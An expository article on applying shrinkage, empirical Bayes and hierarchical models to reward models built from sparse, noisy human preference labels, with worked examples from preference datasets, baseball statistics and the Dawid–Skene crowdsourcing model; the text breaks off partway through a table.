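# Shrinkage and Hierarchical Estimation for Reward Models Trained on Sparse, Noisy Human Feedback

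## How human judgments become a reward model

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgments so that its scores predict which responses people will prefer, and then use the scores to train or steer another language model. The judgments come from annotators, who compare or rate responses. Many annotators contribute a few dozen judgments or fewer, and often only one annotator sees a given prompt. Shrinkage and hierarchical estimation are statistical methods for such sparse data. They estimate something about one annotator or prompt by combining its few judgments with information from the rest of the data. The methods are decades old, but developers mostly don't use them when training reward models.

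### From a prompt to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then have models write two or more responses to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better, because most people find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. To build the reward model, engineers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the whole network until the responses annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

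The finished reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without retraining either model. In both uses, the reward model must score responses that no human has labelled, and the procedure favours responses with high scores, including scores that are high by mistake.

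Annotators may answer on a slider, on an eight-point scale or with a plain choice. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces these answers to pairs with a winner and a loser before training. The link between such pairs and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If responses A and B to the same prompt have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the model puts the probability that an annotator prefers A at

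$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, called the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training minimises the log-loss, which for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model predicts a gap of 1 in favour of A, a label for A has a loss of 0.31 and a label for B has a loss of 1.31. Suppose that across many similar pairs, 73 out of 100 labels go to the better response. A model that predicts a gap of 1 then has an average loss of 0.58 per label. A model that predicts no gap averages 0.69, and one that predicts a gap of 3 averages 0.86, because it gave very low probability to the 27 labels that went the other way. With plenty of labels, minimising the loss therefore moves the gap toward the size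 that matches the observed frequencies. With one label per pair, there is no frequency to match, and a gap fitted to that pair alone would grow without limit.

Comparisons determine only the differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone cannot make a score of 2 on one prompt comparable with a score of 2 on another. The reward has no index for the annotator, which Liu and colleagues point out amounts to assuming that all annotators share the same preference mechanism. The model also assumes a consistent ordering of responses, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

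### What human labels are still for

People are no longer the only source of reward. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and a strong language model can judge many other tasks at a small fraction of the cost of human labels. Liu and colleagues describe both as established alternatives, but they note that checkable rewards say little about tone, helpfulness or safety, and that many systems keep some human supervision because an AI judge passes its biases on to the models it trains. Lambert writes that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, as when choosing the better of two poems. Some systems combine human and AI judgment. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, a median of two people per prompt annotate a pair of responses. A language-model judge then either uses their annotations as context when scoring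 new responses or is trained on them. Human labels remain expensive. By Lambert's account, a typical contract is around $500,000, and much of the early batches is thrown away. If a small set of human labels guides a judge that produces a far larger set, a mistake about what those few people meant can affect more labels than it would if people had produced them all.

### A mostly empty table

We can picture the data as a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each prompt. In the toy version below, four people rate one response per prompt from 0 to 100.

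| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 70 | 65 | 55 | 70 | | | 64 |
| Ben | | 65 | | | | 75 | | 70 |
| Cleo | | | | | | | 20 | 20 |
| Dev | | | | | | | | none |

Eight of the 28 cells contain a rating. Cleo's rating of 20 could mean that Cleo is a harsh rater, that the response to P7 was bad, or that Cleo entered the wrong number by mistake, and nothing else in the table helps us tell which.

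Feedback can be sparse in several ways, which call for different remedies. If there are few labels per annotator (a short row), it is hard to learn how that person judges. If there are few labels per prompt (a column with few entries), it is hard to learn what people in general think about responses to that prompt. Real data has several responses per prompt, so a prompt can have a fair number of labels while each pair of responses has only one.

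Noise in a single label is the chance that the same person, shown the same pair again, would choose differently. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this chance, but it helps the noise average out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true gap between two responses is 1, a single label favors the worse response 27% of the time. With four independent labels, the worse response wins the majority 6% of the time, the better response wins it 71% of the time, and the vote ties 23% of the time.

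Researchers who study individual preferences use the PRISM dataset most often. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts, saw responses from up to four models and rated each response on a slider that recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 per person, but the number varied widely between people. In *PEBS*, a study of shrinkage on reward-model scores, Raj (2026) set a minimum of 6 ratings per person and analysed 1,394 of the participants, who had between 6 and 144 ratings each.

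PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so each opening prompt belongs to one person. In a table of 1,500 people by 8,011 opening prompts, only one cell in 1,500 would be full. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the person from that of the prompt, because a low average might come from a severe rater or from someone who asks questions that models answer badly. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, including one around "Does God exist?" with seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and participants' preferences still differed when the question was the same. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has more comparisons per person, with a median of 67 across 3,603 annotators. But *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that there too the person who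 provides the prompt also labels the responses.

MultiPref, by contrast, has many labels per annotator but few per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 response pairs over 5,323 prompts, with four labels on each pair from a pool of 227 annotators. That is roughly 184 labels per annotator, which is high for the field. To build a smaller training set, *ResponseRank* sampled annotators and kept all of their comparisons, because sampling comparisons at random could have left some annotators with only one.

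In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 annotators each rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, producing 15,000 ratings with none missing. This completeness makes the dataset a useful test bed, though its ratings are of prompts, not the responses a reward model would score.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Annotators per item | Identities released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
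| PRISM | 1,500 | about 46 on average | 1 per opening prompt | yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | usually 1 per prompt | yes |
| MultiPref | 227 | about 184 on average | 4 per response pair | yes |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 | 100 per prompt | yes |
| HelpSteer2 | unknown | unknown | several per response | no |

### Why identities matter

The case in the last row is common. Many public preference datasets do not show which labels came from the same person. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) observe in *Position* that the major datasets either use a single annotator per item or merge several annotators' labels into one consensus label. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 was first released with only average scores. A later release added the individual annotations but did not identify who made them.

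Annotator-level estimation requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Suppose 100 anonymous labels on a pair split 70 to 30. Every annotator might pick A 70% of the time, or 70 annotators might always pick A and 30 always pick B. The labels would look the same in both cases. Distinguishing the cases requires seeing the same person answer twice. If the question were repeated, people would agree with their own first answer 58% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. Datasets seldom repeat a question exactly, so in practice researchers have to use a person's answers on similar items, which only works if they can link those answers. Prompt-level estimation is still possible with anonymous labels because researchers can identify each prompt by its text.

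In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) wanted reliability scores for HelpSteer2's annotators but did not have their identities, so they treated each annotation's position in the record (first, second, third and so on) as if it were a person. The positions differed in average score and in spread, and training with the resulting reliability scores mostly improved their models. The improvement may well be real, but it does not show that the scores measure the reliability of individual annotators. If different annotators fill the third slot on different items, the estimate for that slot is an average over all of them, and differences between slots could just as well reflect how the dataset's creators filled them. Huang and colleagues concede that the substitution may add noise. Real identities are not enough on their own either.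 In MultiPref, where they were available, the annotators with the very lowest reliability scores were mainly people with too few labels for a stable estimate.

### Three ways to pool

Suppose we want to use the toy table to estimate how generous each person is, meaning the average rating they would give over many prompts.

Complete pooling ignores who gave which rating. The eight ratings average 60, so everyone gets 60. The ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model does the same with preferences by fitting one set of parameters to everyone's labels. With no pooling, each person's estimate comes only from their own ratings, so Cleo gets 20 from a single rating and Dev gets no estimate. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the person's own mean and the common mean, giving the person's own mean more weight when it is based on more ratings.

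| | Complete pooling | No pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (5 ratings) | 60 | 64 | 62.5 |
| Ben (2 ratings) | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| Cleo (1 rating) | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Dev (0 ratings) | 60 | none | 60 |

The last column gives Ana's own average a weight of 5/8, Ben's 2/5 and Cleo's 1/4. These weights are right if the variance in one person's ratings across prompts is three times the variance in true averages across people. They shift Cleo's estimate by 30 points, which helps if the 20 was a fluke but hurts if Cleo really is that severe.

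Researchers keep most of the reward model common to everyone and let a small part vary by person, because complete no pooling would mean training a separate network for each person on a few dozen ratings, which is far too few. Raj, for example, fits two numbers per annotator on top of a shared score, one for where the person's scale starts and one for how far it stretches.

Complete pooling can work almost as well as modeling individual users. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later and chatted with several language models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's pooled preferences. Another also had a learned profile for each participant, built as a mixture of components common to all users, which resembles partial pooling. Both learned directly from the preferences, with no separate reward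 model. Participants preferred each of them to a generic model, but the individual profiles added only a marginal gain over pooling. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may do so well partly because people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model can pick up some of the difference from the prompt without knowing who is asking.

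## How shrinkage works

In the toy table, Ana's own average had a weight of 5/8 and Cleo's had a weight of 1/4. Each weight is calculated from two variances. One measures how much annotators' true values differ from one another, and the other measures how far an annotator's noisy average tends to fall from their true value.

### The weight for normal data

Suppose annotator $j$ has a true value $\theta_j$, such as the number of points by which this person tends to rate above or below other people. Across annotators, the true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. We can't observe $\theta_j$. We observe $y_j$, the average from the annotator's $n_j$ labels, which is normally distributed around $\theta_j$ with sampling variance $V_j = \sigma^2/n_j$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single label:

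$$\theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad y_j \mid \theta_j \sim N(\theta_j, V_j)$$

Assume for now that we know $\mu$, $\tau^2$ and $V_j$, and drop the subscript. Take any weighted average $wy + (1-w)\mu$ as the estimate. Its error has two independent parts: $w$ times the noise in $y$, and $1-w$ times the distance between $\mu$ and $\theta$. The expected squared error is therefore

$$w^2 V + (1-w)^2\tau^2$$

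No pooling means $w = 1$, which gives an error of $V$. Complete pooling means $w = 0$, which gives $\tau^2$. The derivative with respect to $w$ is $2wV - 2(1-w)\tau^2$, and it equals zero at the shrinkage weight $\omega$:

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = \frac{\tau^2 V}{\tau^2 + V}$$

This error is smaller than both $V$ and $\tau^2$ whenever neither is zero. With the right variances, partial pooling therefore has a lower average error than either no pooling or complete pooling, however many labels the annotator has given.

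The weight $\omega$ gives the best weighted average for any distributions with these means and variances, because the argument did not use normality. If the distributions are normal, Bayes' rule shows that the distribution of $\theta$ given $y$ is also normal, with mean $\omega y + (1-\omega)\mu$ and variance $\omega V$. In that case, no function of the data has a lower expected squared error than this mean.

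Since $V = \sigma^2/n$, we can also write the weight as $n/(n + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$. Shrinkage therefore has the same effect as adding $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra labels, each equal to the population mean. In the toy table this ratio was 3, so Ana's five ratings got a weight of 5/(5 + 3).

### An example with PRISM ratings

Raj estimated these quantities from PRISM as part of a method for calibrating reward models. The offsets, which are how high or low each person rates after accounting for a shared reward score for the response, had a variance $\tau^2$ of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 11 points on a 100-point scale. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of 23.5 points around the fit, so $\sigma^2$ is about 552 and the population mean counts as $\sigma^2/\tau^2 \approx 4.8$ extra ratings.

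| Labels from the annotator | Weight on own average | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 276 | 116 | 82 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 92 | 116 | 51 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 11 | 116 | 10 |

When an annotator has given only two ratings, their own average is a much worse estimate than assuming they are typical. Their average becomes the better estimate at five ratings. Partial pooling helps most in the middle of the table and makes little difference by 50 ratings.

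If a person's six ratings average 20 points below what the shared score predicts, their estimated offset is −11 points, with a standard deviation of about 7.

The weights may be slightly low. Raj's 23.5 is the scatter around a single fit for everyone, so it may include some of the differences between people. If it includes all of the offset variance, the weight at six labels should be 0.61 instead of 0.56.

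Shrunk estimates are also less spread out than the true values. With six labels per annotator, the raw averages would have a standard deviation of 14.4 points, the true offsets 10.8 and the shrunk estimates 8.0. A count of very harsh annotators would therefore be too high if based on the raw averages and too low if based on the shrunk estimates, even though the shrunk estimates are the better guess for each person.

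### Stein's result

We derived shrinkage by assuming that the true values come from a population distribution and therefore cluster. Stein (1956) showed in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* that shrinkage can reduce expected error without that assumption.

Stein studied the problem of estimating $p$ unknown means $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_p$, which are fixed numbers rather than draws from a distribution. For each mean we get one independent observation $x_i$, normally distributed around $\theta_i$ with variance 1. The obvious estimate of $\theta_i$ is $x_i$, and its total expected squared error over all the means is $p$. Stein proved that when $p$ is at least three, some other estimator has a lower total expected squared error whatever the true means are. No such estimator exists when $p$ is one or two.

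Stein's first version, as Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) describe it, left two constants open, one to be small enough and the other large enough. Stein and his student Willard James gave an explicit formula in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961):

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{p-2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x_i, \qquad \lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^p x_i^2$$

This is the James–Stein estimator. If all the true means are zero, its total error is 2, however large $p$ is. The error rises toward $p$ as the means move away from zero, but never reaches it. Any guess fixed in advance can replace zero as the target. If we shrink toward the average of the observations instead, the constant becomes $p-3$, the sum of squares uses distances from that average, and the guarantee holds only with at least four means.

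The expected value of $\sum x_i^2$ is $\sum\theta_i^2 + p$, so the observations lie farther from the target than the true means do, on average by a known amount in total squared distance. Shrinking the observations toward the target removes some of this excess. The theorem holds even if the means are unrelated, but the gain will be tiny unless they lie near the target.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applies the estimator to 18 baseball players. It uses each player's batting average (the share of attempts that succeed) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The formula put a weight of only 0.21 on a player's own record. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 on the paper's transformed scale, and the shrunk estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Efron and Morris say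 they chose their examples because they expected the method to do well, so the size of the gain may not be typical.

The theorem does not apply directly to annotators, because it assumes equal sampling variances and annotators give very different numbers of labels. The James–Stein formula multiplies every distance from the target by the same factor, whereas $\omega$ differs from person to person. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) notes that with unequal variances the guarantee holds for a version of the error that gives more weight to individuals with more data. It can fail for the plain sum of squared errors, depending on how the sample sizes vary. The person-specific weights therefore depend on the population model.

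### The total and the individual

Both results concern an average or a total. Neither promises anything to a particular annotator. Suppose someone's true value lies a distance $d$ from the population mean. If this same person labelled again and again, the shrunk estimate would have an expected squared error of

$$\omega^2 V + (1-\omega)^2 d^2$$

The first term is smaller than $V$, the error of the person's own average, and the second grows with the square of the person's distance $d$ from the mean. Shrinkage increases the error when $d^2 > 2\tau^2 + V$. With the PRISM values and six labels, this happens for people more than 18 points from the mean, who make up about 9% of annotators if offsets are normally distributed. Shrinkage cuts the error from 92 to 29 for a person exactly at the mean and raises it to 205 for a person 30 points away.

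We can't exempt the cases where shrinkage increases the error, because identifying them would require knowing $d$, which is what we are trying to estimate. The increase can also be large. Efron and Morris found that the James–Stein error for a single mean among $k$ can be as much as $k/4$ times the error of the raw observation.

The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, by Efron and Hastie, simulates 1,000 early seasons for the 18 players, treating each player's later average as his true ability. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by 39% but did worse than the raw averages for four players, the two best and the two worst. For Roberto Clemente, the typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077, and all 1,000 shrunk estimates were below his true ability. Statisticians have rules that cap how far shrinkage can move an estimate, but these rules reduce the total error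 by less.

### Estimating the population from the data

In practice we don't know $\mu$ or $\tau^2$. In the 1950s Herbert Robbins proposed estimating the prior distribution from the data, an approach now called empirical Bayes. Each annotator's true value is one draw from the population, so a thousand noisy averages carry a lot of information about the population's distribution, even if each one is a poor estimate of its own annotator's true value.

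Robbins didn't assume a shape for the population. Brown applies his idea to normal data with a formula in which the population distribution doesn't appear at all. If $g$ is the density of the observed averages among annotators with sampling variance $V$, then the best estimate for someone with average $y$ is

$$E[\theta \mid y] = y + V\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from a smoothed histogram of observed averages. Where the histogram slopes upward, the correction is positive, so each estimate moves toward more common nearby values. If the population is normal, $g$ is normal with variance $\tau^2 + V$, and the formula reduces to shrinkage with weight $\omega$. If the population has two humps, the estimate for a person near the lower hump moves toward that hump rather than the overall mean.

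Efron and Morris made the more restrictive assumption that the population is normal, which leaves only $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ to estimate. With a known mean and sampling variances of 1, the observations have variance $1+\tau^2$, and $(k-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(1+\tau^2)$, where $S$ is the sum of squared distances from the mean. Putting this estimate into the Bayes formula gives the James–Stein estimator. A Bayesian who estimates the prior from the data therefore gets the same rule that James and Stein justified without any prior.

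Estimating $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ adds little error if the population is large enough. By Efron and Hastie's formula, with 20 individuals and a true weight of one half, the total expected error is 20 for the raw averages, 10 for shrinkage with known $\mu$ and $\tau^2$, and 11.5 for shrinkage with estimated values.

When annotators have different numbers of labels, the simplest estimate of $\tau^2$ matches moments. The observed variance of the averages contains both the true differences and the noise, so we subtract the average sampling variance:

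$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{Var}_j(y_j) - \overline{V}\right)$$

If every PRISM annotator had six ratings, we would expect the averages to have a variance of about 208, and subtracting the 92 due to noise would leave 116. In a small sample, the averages may vary less than we would expect from noise alone. The subtraction then gives a negative number, which the formula replaces with zero because a variance can't be negative. Every weight is then zero, so every annotator gets the population mean. The James–Stein formula has the same problem, because when $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is less than $p-2$ the multiplier is negative and moves estimates past the target. Setting the multiplier to zero in those cases lowers the total error further.

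### Too few annotators, or the wrong variance

The precision of the $\tau^2$ estimate depends mostly on the number of annotators. With the PRISM values and six ratings per annotator, ten annotators give an estimate of 116 with a standard error of about 98, and the estimate would be zero roughly one time in eleven. The standard error falls to about 30 with 100 annotators and about 8 with 1,394.

Moderate errors in $\tau^2$ do little harm. At six ratings, using half the true $\tau^2$ raises the expected squared error from 51 to 57, and using twice the true value raises it to 56. The increases are small because the error curve is flat near the best weight. Raj estimated the PRISM offset variance by a second method and got a figure 11% different, which at six ratings would change the error by well under 1%. But setting $\tau^2$ to zero more than doubles the error, to 116, which is worse than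 not shrinking at all.

Raj also used simulations to measure how much having to estimate the variance increases the error. He ran them on the other quantity he fits for each annotator, how far the person stretches the scale. With 1,394 annotators, the error rose by about 0.2%. With 100, it rose by about 4% on average, but by 12% or more in the worst 5% of runs, and in one run it nearly doubled.

The sampling variance can also be wrong. Raj found that with around three ratings per person, shrinkage predicted held-out ratings worse than a single fit for everyone. This shouldn't happen on average if the variances are correct. Three ratings are probably too few to fit two numbers per person and also estimate how noisy those numbers are.

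Efron and Morris give a real example in which $\tau^2$ is poorly known. They estimated how common the infection toxoplasmosis was in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to what each city's age distribution would predict. Their best estimate of the variance between cities was 0.0122, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.0040 to 0.0372. For a city whose rate had a standard error of 0.07, that range allows a weight from 0.45 to 0.88. The shrunk estimates beat the raw rates across the whole range, but by an uncertain amount, with roughly half the squared error at one end and a seventh of it at the other.

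Full hierarchical Bayes treats $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ as unknowns with their own prior distributions. Empirical Bayes picks one value of $\tau^2$ and treats it as known, whereas full Bayes averages the shrunk estimates over every plausible value, giving more weight to values that fit the data better. The difference is clearest when the moment estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero. Empirical Bayes then treats all annotators as identical, with no uncertainty about it, while full Bayes still gives some weight to each person's own labels and reports wider uncertainty. The two approaches should give almost the same answers with 1,394 annotators but can differ a lot with ten, when the prior chosen for $\tau^2$ also matters a lot.

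Neither approach protects against a population model that is wrong in kind.

### Whom to pool

Sharing one $\mu$ and one $\tau^2$ requires exchangeability, the assumption that nothing distinguishes the individuals before we see their labels. Whether this holds depends partly on what the analyst knows. A baseball fan in 1970 knew that Clemente had been an outstanding hitter for years, so for that fan he was not exchangeable with the other 17 players.

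Brown's study is a hard test of this assumption because it pools pitchers with other players. He used the first half of the 2005 season to predict batting averages in the second half for all 567 major-league players with at least 11 attempts. Pitchers, whom teams choose for their throwing, batted 0.153 on average, while everyone else batted 0.255. The table shows each method's estimated squared error as a share of the error from using each player's own first-half average.

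| Method | Everyone in one pool | Nonpitchers alone | Pitchers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average (no pooling) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pool average (complete pooling) | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Empirical Bayes, moment estimate | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Empirical Bayes, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Full Bayes, flat prior | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Empirical Bayes, no assumed shape | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
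| James–Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

With all players in a single pool, full Bayes and the version that estimated $\tau^2$ by maximum likelihood (choosing the value that makes the data most probable) both did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Brown traces the failure to a link between ability and sample size. Nonpitchers had 158 attempts on average and pitchers 25. Both methods rely mainly on players with many attempts, who are better hitters and closer together in ability, so they estimated too small a $\tau^2$ and shrank too much. Pitchers had the least data, so their estimates moved furthest, toward a centre that reflected nonpitchers' ability and was too high for pitchers, equivalent to a batting average of about 0.27.

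Robbins's approach did better because it could detect, at least roughly, the separate cluster of low averages. But it needs data on many individuals, and on the 81 pitchers alone it did worse than the methods that assume a normal population.

Knowing whether a player was a pitcher helped far more than any choice of method. Predicting each player by the average for his profession left 38% of the raw error among nonpitchers and 13% among pitchers, so at most 38% overall, while the best method for the single pool left 51%. Within each profession, most of the differences between methods in the table are too small to mean much. Brown's simulations suggest that chance alone could easily shift the differences among nonpitchers by 0.05 to 0.20, and the only ranking he considers certain is that the raw averages come last.

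The same problem could arise with annotators. If people who leave after a handful of labels judge differently from people who stay for hundreds, a person's label count is evidence of how they judge, and the standard model doesn't use that evidence.

### Changing the target

When we know something relevant about individuals, we can build it into the population mean. In place of a single $\mu$, each person gets a predicted value $m_j$, which may be a group average or the output of a regression on several characteristics:

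$$\hat\theta_j = \omega_j y_j + (1-\omega_j)\,m_j$$

The variance $\tau^2$ now measures only the differences that the characteristics don't explain. It is smaller than before, so estimates shrink more, but toward a better target.

Suppose the PRISM offsets came from two equally large groups with averages of +8 and −8. The group difference would account for 64 of the 115.7 variance, leaving 51.7 within groups. With six ratings per person, the weight on a person's own ratings would drop from 0.56 to 0.36, and the expected squared error would drop from 51 to 33. If one person from each group gave six ratings averaging 20 points below the shared prediction, the estimate would be −12 for the person from the low group and −2 for the person from the high group. The difference comes entirely from group membership. Shrinking toward group averages lowers the error on average, but it also makes a person's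 estimate depend on how other people in their group rated.

This approach would help little in the real PRISM data. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. Only gender was detectably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the offset's variance. Using gender would lower the error at six ratings by about 1%.

Splitting a pool also leaves fewer individuals for estimating each group's variance. Efron and Morris tried splitting 17 quantities from a computer simulation into groups of nine and eight, which they had reason to expect would differ in spread. The total error was 18.9 for the raw values, 10.2 with one pool and 9.9 with two. Separate pools clearly reduce error when the group means lie far apart, as with pitchers, but one pool may do just as well when they don't.

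### Labels that are choices

The weight formula suits ratings on a long scale. A reward model usually learns from choices between two responses, and those cause several problems.

The noise depends on the quantity we want to estimate. If an annotator picks the longer response with probability $q$, the share of longer picks in $n$ pairs has variance $q(1-q)/n$. An annotator who picks the longer response in three pairs out of three has an observed share of 100% and an apparent sampling variance of zero, so the formula would give that share full weight. Brown avoids this with an arcsine transformation, which makes the variance close to $1/(4n)$ whatever $q$ is, but he uses it only for players with more than ten attempts. Many annotators have fewer labels than that on any one kind of pair.

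The beta-binomial model handles small counts directly. It assumes that $q$ varies across annotators according to a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters $a$ and $b$. After $k$ longer picks in $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat q = \frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

The population again acts as $a+b$ extra labels, $a$ of which favor the longer response. With $a = 6$ and $b = 4$, the typical annotator picks the longer response 60% of the time. If an annotator picks it three times out of three, the estimate for that annotator moves to 69%, and thirty out of thirty moves it to 90%.

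This model treats all of an annotator's pairs as alike, which preference data rarely are, since a long answer may be much better than its rival in one pair and much worse in the next. A logistic random-effects model keeps the Bradley–Terry form and adds a term for the person:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + u_j d)}}, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $d$ is how much longer A is than B, and $u_j$ is annotator $j$'s individual preference for length. The annotator effect has to multiply some difference between the responses, because a person's general generosity shifts both rewards equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The rating offsets in the PRISM example therefore have no counterpart in choices.

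$u_j$ has no closed formula, so software has to find it numerically. Suppose $\tau^2 = 1$ and the pairs are evenly matched apart from a length difference of 1. Without pooling, an annotator who has picked the longer response every time gets an infinite $u_j$, even after one label. With pooling, the most probable value is 0.40 after one label, which means a 60% chance of picking the longer response, and 1.18 after five, which means 76%. The weight also no longer depends only on the number of labels. A choice between evenly matched responses carries about five times as much information about $u_j$ as one where the probability is already 95%, because the annotator's answer in the second case was nearly certain.

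Stein's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to data that aren't normally distributed. James and Stein stated that the usual estimator can also be improved on without normality, but they had no formula they were willing to recommend for that case. In *Shrinking the Variance*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the same reservation about training a language model on answers that a program marks right or wrong. They still derive a weight of the familiar form for combining each prompt's average reward with the overall average, and the derivation needs only the variances.

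The normal model can give a very inaccurate forecast of the benefit when it is applied to the wrong kind of label. Raj uses the estimated variances to forecast the improvement before running his method on a dataset. On four datasets that he treated as continuous, the forecast was within 0.2 percentage points of the result. On MultiPref, where annotators choose among five ordered preference levels, the forecast was an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%.

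## Annotator reliability and the evidence from crowdsourcing

The quantities we have shrunk so far describe an annotator's habits, such as rating high or preferring long answers. Reliability is how closely an annotator's labels follow an answer that we assume is the same for all annotators. When questions have right answers, reliability is the fraction the annotator gets right. Crowdsourcing researchers, who study how to get usable data from large numbers of untrained people, have long worked on estimating reliability when nobody knows the right answers in advance.

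### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Majority vote gives everyone's label the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, instead gives each annotator a table of error rates. Write $\beta_{j,k,l}$ for the probability that annotator $j$ gives label $l$ when the true answer is $k$, and $\pi_k$ for the share of questions whose true answer is $k$. If annotator $j$ gives question $i$ the label $y_{ij}$, the probability that the true answer to question $i$ is $k$ is proportional to

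$$\pi_k \prod_j \beta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Multiplying the terms assumes that, once we know the true answer, one annotator's mistake tells us nothing about whether another annotator will make one.

The formula is simpler for yes-or-no questions if both answers are equally common and each annotator has a single accuracy $p_j$. Each label then adds a weight of $\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$ to the log-odds of the answer it supports. An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one annotator at 90% outweighs five at 60% who all give the opposite answer. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that, where a label counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

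We know neither the true answers nor the annotators' accuracies, but each would let us estimate the other, so the usual algorithm alternates between them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions. All three agree on 12 of them. Cleo disagrees with the other two on 5, Ben on 2 and Ana on 1. We start by treating the majority answer as true, which makes Ana right on 19 questions, Ben on 18 and Cleo on 15. We use these accuracies to weight their answers and calculate the probability that each majority answer is correct. We then recompute the accuracies, counting each answer as partly right and partly wrong according to its probability, and repeat until the estimates stop changing.

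| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cleo's accuracy | Probability that Ana is wrong where she is alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95% | 90% | 75% | 59% |
| Round 2 | 95% | 89% | 72% | 51% |
| Final | 98% | 86% | 71% | 21% |

The final estimates overturn the majority on the question where Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cleo. Ana agrees with Ben on 17 questions and with Cleo on 14, while Ben and Cleo agree with each other on only 13. The best explanation within the model is that Ana is nearly always right and the other two make separate mistakes.

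The labels alone can't rule out a mirror image of this solution, in which every answer is reversed and the three accuracies are 2%, 14% and 29%. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually avoids it. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) shows how to constrain this kind of model to exclude annotators who are worse than chance, or allow them where they may exist.

### Error rates from a population

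Twenty questions are weak evidence that an annotator is 98% accurate. The hierarchical version of Dawid–Skene treats each annotator's error rates as draws from a population distribution, which it also estimates. Carpenter (2011) applied it to people judging whether documents were relevant to a search, with separate distributions for their accuracy on relevant and irrelevant documents.

If each annotator has a single accuracy, a beta distribution can describe how accuracy varies across annotators, as in the beta-binomial model. A Beta(8,2) distribution has an average accuracy of 80% and has the same effect as adding ten answers to each annotator's record, eight of them right. The table applies this distribution to annotators we tested on questions with known answers.

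| Right answers | Raw accuracy | Raw weight | Shrunk accuracy | Shrunk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.00 | $+\infty$ | 0.83 | 1.61 |
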